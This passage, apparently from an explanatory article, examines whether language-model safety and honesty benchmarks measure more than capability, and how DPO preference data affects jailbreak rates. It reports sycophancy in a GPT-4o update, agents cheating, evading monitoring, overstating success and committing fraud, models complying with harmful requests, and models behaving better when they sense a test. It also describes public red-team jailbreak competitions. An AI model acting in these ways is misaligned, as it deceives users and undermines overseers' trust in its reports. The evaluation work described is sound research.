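High chat scores mostly reflected capability, and more capable models flattered users more. Ren and colleagues used the word "safetywashing" for presenting gains in ability as gains in safety, and concluded that about half of the safety tests they examined allow it.

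The study compares these figures with the average correlation between two ability tests, which was 67.5%. That makes the chat benchmarks look a little more like ability tests than they are, because a combined score is less noisy than a single test and so correlates better with other measures. A fairer comparison is with the correlation between a typical ability test and $PC_1$, which should be about 84%, given that $PC_1$ accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the ability tests. MT-Bench's correlation is close to that, but Chatbot Arena's is well below it, so users' votes reflect a good deal besides ability. The study doesn't identify what else they reflect, though style is an obvious candidate.

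The old Open LLM Leaderboard is the weakest evidence of safety or honesty. Five of its six tests are among the 12 that Ren and colleagues used to define general ability, and the sixth is TruthfulQA. A high average across the six was therefore almost purely a sign of ability.

With 26 models, a correlation of −31% could easily be chance, so the study is weak evidence that capable models are easier to jailbreak, but much better evidence that they are not reliably harder to jailbreak. A high correlation with capability also doesn't prove that a test is bad, since some good qualities may really improve with ability.

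These comparisons are also between models of very different sizes, from half a billion parameters to well over a hundred billion. A test that mostly tracks ability across such a range can still be informative about one model before and after DPO. Ren and colleagues give an example from calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model gives an answer with confidence $c$ and is right with probability $P$, one common measure, the Brier score, is on average

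$$(P - c)^2 + P(1 - P),$$

where lower is better. Suppose model A is 80% confident and right 90% of the time, while model B is 50% confident and right 50% of the time. B is perfectly calibrated, yet its Brier score is 0.25 and A's is 0.10, because A knows more. Across models, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, but a measure that uses only the first term had a correlation of 20.1%. If two versions of a model know the same amount, the second term is equal and the Brier score compares their calibration fairly.

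The study's calibration results are also its closest measure of how fine-tuning affects honesty. Chat models' calibration errors were on average 11.5% larger than base models'. The chat models had gone through various mixtures of SFT and preference tuning, so this figure doesn't show which stage caused the increase.

### What TruthfulQA does and doesn't measure

TruthfulQA was the only test in the leaderboard's average that arguably measured honesty. It has two multiple-choice forms, MC1 and MC2. Ren and colleagues used MC1, in which each question has one true answer and several false ones, and the model gets a point if it gives the true one the highest probability. The leaderboard used MC2, which measures the share of probability the model gives to all the true answers combined.

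Both forms measure whether a model assigns higher probability to prewritten true statements than to prewritten popular falsehoods. Neither requires the model to write an answer, so neither can detect invented facts or sources. The score gives credit for admitting ignorance only when that is one of the listed answers. It also measures truthfulness rather than honesty. Ren and colleagues explain the usual distinction, which is that a statement is truthful if it matches the world and honest if it matches what the model "believes". A model that "believes" the right answer but agrees with a mistaken user is dishonest, and TruthfulQA can't detect this because its questions don't include a user's opinion.

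Zephyr's results show how misleading TruthfulQA scores can be. Zephyr got 57.4, while Llama-2-Chat-70B got 44.9. General ability can't explain the gap, because the Llama model scored eight points higher on MMLU. TruthfulQA prompts in Zephyr's preference data may have helped, but Mistral AI's chat model, which had only been through SFT, got 56.3. The scores probably depend on the base model and the style of the fine-tuning data, rather than showing that Meta's heavily safety-trained model is less truthful than two small models with little or no safety training. DPO on programming examples alone had raised another model's score by nine points.

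### Equal test scores, unequal safety

If fixed tests missed safety, two DPO models could have the same average score and respond very differently to requests for help with a crime. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found something close to this in *More is Less*. They gave six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, the same SFT, half on UltraFeedback and half on the safety dataset SafeRLHF. They then ran DPO on 10,000 prompts, varying only the source of the chosen and rejected answers.

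One set of models trained on UltraFeedback's prompts and took five of the leaderboard's six tests, all except GSM8K. A second set trained on SafeRLHF's prompts and received 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection. GPT-4o graded the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5, and a 5 counted as a successful attack. The last column below shows the average success rate across all six models.

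| Source of the preference pairs | Llama-3.1-8B, five-test average | Llama-3.1-8B, successful attacks | Six models, successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers, best and worst picked by a reward model | 58% | 16% | 14% |
| Eleven models' answers, picked by a reward model | 58% | 30% | 22% |
| The dataset's original pairs | 58% | 27% | 26% |
| Six small models' answers, picked by a reward model | 58% | 26% | 28% |
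| GPT-4o's answer chosen, the model's own rejected | 58% | 56% | 54% |
| A larger open model's answer chosen, the model's own rejected | 56% | 50% | 55% |
| The dataset's chosen answer, the model's own rejected | 57% | 64% | 57% |

The test averages barely differ, but the rate of successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B varies by a factor of four. With 100 requests, each rate has a margin of error of up to about 10 points, so the gaps between neighbouring rows could be due to chance. The gap between 16% and 56% is too large to be explained by chance.

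In all six models, training on pairs with GPT-4o's answers gave a TruthfulQA score 4 to 11 points higher than training on the model's own answers, but also a much higher rate of successful attacks. Someone choosing between the two sources by TruthfulQA score would have picked the less safe one. The TruthfulQA scores and attack rates come from separate runs on different prompts, so no single trained model had both results.

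Wang and colleagues think the model learned a shortcut during DPO. When GPT-4o wrote every chosen answer, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a simple classifier could tell chosen answers from rejected ones nearly perfectly. The model could lower its loss by imitating GPT-4o's style, without learning which requests to refuse. When both answers came from the model itself, they had the same style, so any remaining difference was more likely to concern safety.

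The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The team tried to remove the shortcut from pairs that combined the dataset's chosen answers with the model's own rejected ones. Matching the answers' lengths changed the attack rate from 51% to 49%, matching their relevance raised it to 53%, and cleaning up their formatting raised it to 60%, so the shortcut was not length, relevance or formatting alone.

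The table of attack rates leaves out the models before DPO, so it can't show whether DPO made any of them safer than they were after SFT. A model could also get a low attack rate by refusing everything, and the five general tests would not reveal this because they include no harmless questions that sound dangerous.

These results matter for community fine-tunes because many developers paired a strong model's answers with a weak one's. For example, Intel's popular Orca pairs use GPT-4's answers as the chosen ones and the old LLaMA-13B's as the rejected ones. UltraFeedback is less extreme, since both answers come from the same pool of models.

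### When users preferred a less honest model

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Within days, users posted examples of it praising terrible business plans and supporting people's decisions to stop taking medication. OpenAI started withdrawing the update on 28 April and called the model's behaviour sycophantic.

OpenAI later said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the launch, the new version did well on OpenAI's usual tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that it was slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it launched the update based on the positive results.

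This is unusually direct evidence that user approval and honesty can diverge. A company optimised a model partly for approval, found that approval had risen, and released the model, which told people what they wanted to hear. Ren and colleagues' correlation for sycophancy suggests that making the model more capable would not have solved the problem.

The case isn't evidence against DPO specifically, because OpenAI described using reinforcement learning with several rewards and had changed several things at once. But the danger comes from the ratings, so it applies to any method that learns from them, including DPO variants such as KTO.

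Users as a group stopped liking the model, and OpenAI withdrew it because of their complaints. Users' immediate approval of single answers had misled the company, and Chatbot Arena votes record the same kind of approval. People who have just been told that their plan is brilliant are poorly placed to judge the answer critically.

### Arena's rankings of conduct

By 2026 the companies that rank models had begun to measure conduct directly. Arena announced an Alignment Index in October. According to IT之家, it covers three kinds of misconduct: taking actions the user didn't ask for, attributing statements or facts to the wrong source, and claiming to have finished a task when the model hasn't, which Arena calls "deceptive completion". The last two concern honesty, and neither TruthfulQA nor a vote on a single answer would reliably catch them.

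The preliminary index put several OpenAI models at the top, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. A month earlier, the top ten in Arena's chat ranking included seven entries for Claude models and none for OpenAI models. New models came out in between, so the two lists don't compare the same products. Still, if votes for the better answer also favored the best-behaved models, the lists would probably look more alike.

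An index of behaviour in real use may compare models that were given different work, a problem that fixed tests avoid. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, models that write and run code by themselves. Severe evasion of monitoring occurred in about 2% of sessions, as did severe overstatement of success. But each model had worked on a different, non-random set of sessions, and the LessWrong version of the study includes a warning not to rely on comparisons between models. Arena can reduce this problem if it assigns models to users at random, as it does for votes.

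On 3 December Arena published a second ranking, which measures how often agents carry out dangerous requests. Phoenix Technology (凤凰网科技), a Chinese news site, describes the design. Arena searched 180,000 real conversations for requests that a model should refuse and kept 735, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. It gave each of 15 open-weight models every request five times, inside a sandbox with no internet connection or access to real accounts. Other models then graded whether the agent had actually helped.

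On average, the agents complied in about 15% of runs, with rates ranging from 3.6% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. An average of 28.8% of requests succeeded at least once in five tries, compared with 68.3% for M3.1 Flash. M3.1 Flash must comply with some requests almost every time and with others almost never, because if every request had a 44.2% chance of succeeding on each try, about 95% would have succeeded at least once. Its score therefore depends heavily on which requests Arena selected.

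The ranking also showed that in 29.5% of cases an agent took some action before finally refusing, which a test of written answers would miss. Agents that began by using a tool complied 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that began by writing a reply. Making an agent write first might improve safety, or agents may tend to write first when they have already identified a request as dangerous.

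*FraudBench* (Kolt, 2026) found a similar gap between what models say and what they do. It tested 20 models in 159 scenarios, based on American court cases, in which they could mislead someone but were not told to. The models recommended fraud 3.0% of the time when advising a user, wrote fraudulent messages 14.7% of the time, and committed fraud 21.4% of the time when acting on the user's behalf. The scores that established DPO's reputation all came from models that only answered questions.

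### Gray Swan's tracker

At about the same time, the security startup Gray Swan launched a broader public record, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It reports on 78 models and 17 benchmarks, which cover topics including help with chemical and biological weapons, cheating, sycophancy and manipulative design. The cheating test gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures the share of runs in which they cheat.

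In Gray Swan's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did worst, cheating in 62.8%. That model had tied for seventh place in Arena's chat ranking in September, within 13 points of the leader, so people liked its answers about as much as those of the top models. One model can't establish a general pattern, but this result shows that a high Arena score can't be relied on as a sign of honest work.

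In *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Whitehead (2026) reports that open-weight models fared worst on the tracker overall. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a closed model, is an exception on at least one test, and a single safety average would hide that.

Gray Swan also pays the public to attack models. In its November competition, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only about a quarter of the participants broke a model, and they averaged 133 successes each. The results therefore depend on a fairly small number of skilled attackers and on which models they focused on.

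### Old weaknesses in the new rankings

The old leaderboard's worst problem was that its questions were public. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private, so outsiders can't check them. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces another new index, which rewards models for refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. This fixes a fault in tests like AdvBench, where a model that refuses everything earns a perfect score. But four of the index's five parts are public tests, and developers can train on those just as they trained on GSM8K. Arena took its 735 requests from real chats instead of an existing test. But developers that serve their own models receive the prompts users send, so some may already have had a few of these requests in their data.

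Judge models still do much of the grading. Deciding whether an agent helped with a fraud is a narrower question than deciding which of two essays is better, and length and charm should matter less, but it can still be hard. Wang and colleagues also graded their attacks with an older method, which looks for stock phrases of refusal. For one Mistral model, the older method counted 89% of attacks as successful, while GPT-4o counted 3%. There is also less evidence that judges are reliable on this kind of question. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a benchmark of 37 alignment behaviours in conversations where a user keeps pushing, cites GPT-4's agreement of over 80% with people on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. That figure measures agreement about which answers people prefer. A judge could match people's preferences and still overlook a lie, particularly one that human raters would also have missed.

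Conflicts of interest also remain. Arena sells evaluations to developers it ranks, and its first agent safety ranking left out the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Arena calls the ranking a preview and plans to test closed models in the same way, so the omission may only be a matter of timing. Gray Swan sells security products, and its tracker includes results for a version of Nemotron that carries the name of its own Cygnet line. Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and an OpenAI model has the best score on the cheating test. None of this is evidence of bias, and Gray Swan publishes an independence policy. But when test questions are private, readers have to rely more on trust than they did with the Open LLM Leaderboard, where anyone could rerun a test and find mistakes.

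A newer problem is that a model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested. Arena said in October that fixed benchmarks stop working once this happens. A sandbox with no internet connection gives an agent a fairly strong clue that it is in a test.

Like Chatbot Arena, all of these rankings score finished products, so they can't show whether DPO caused a model's good or bad conduct. Running the same tests on one model before and after its DPO stage could show this. Developers such as the Allen Institute for AI publish both versions of some models, and Arena's sandbox already accepts open weights.
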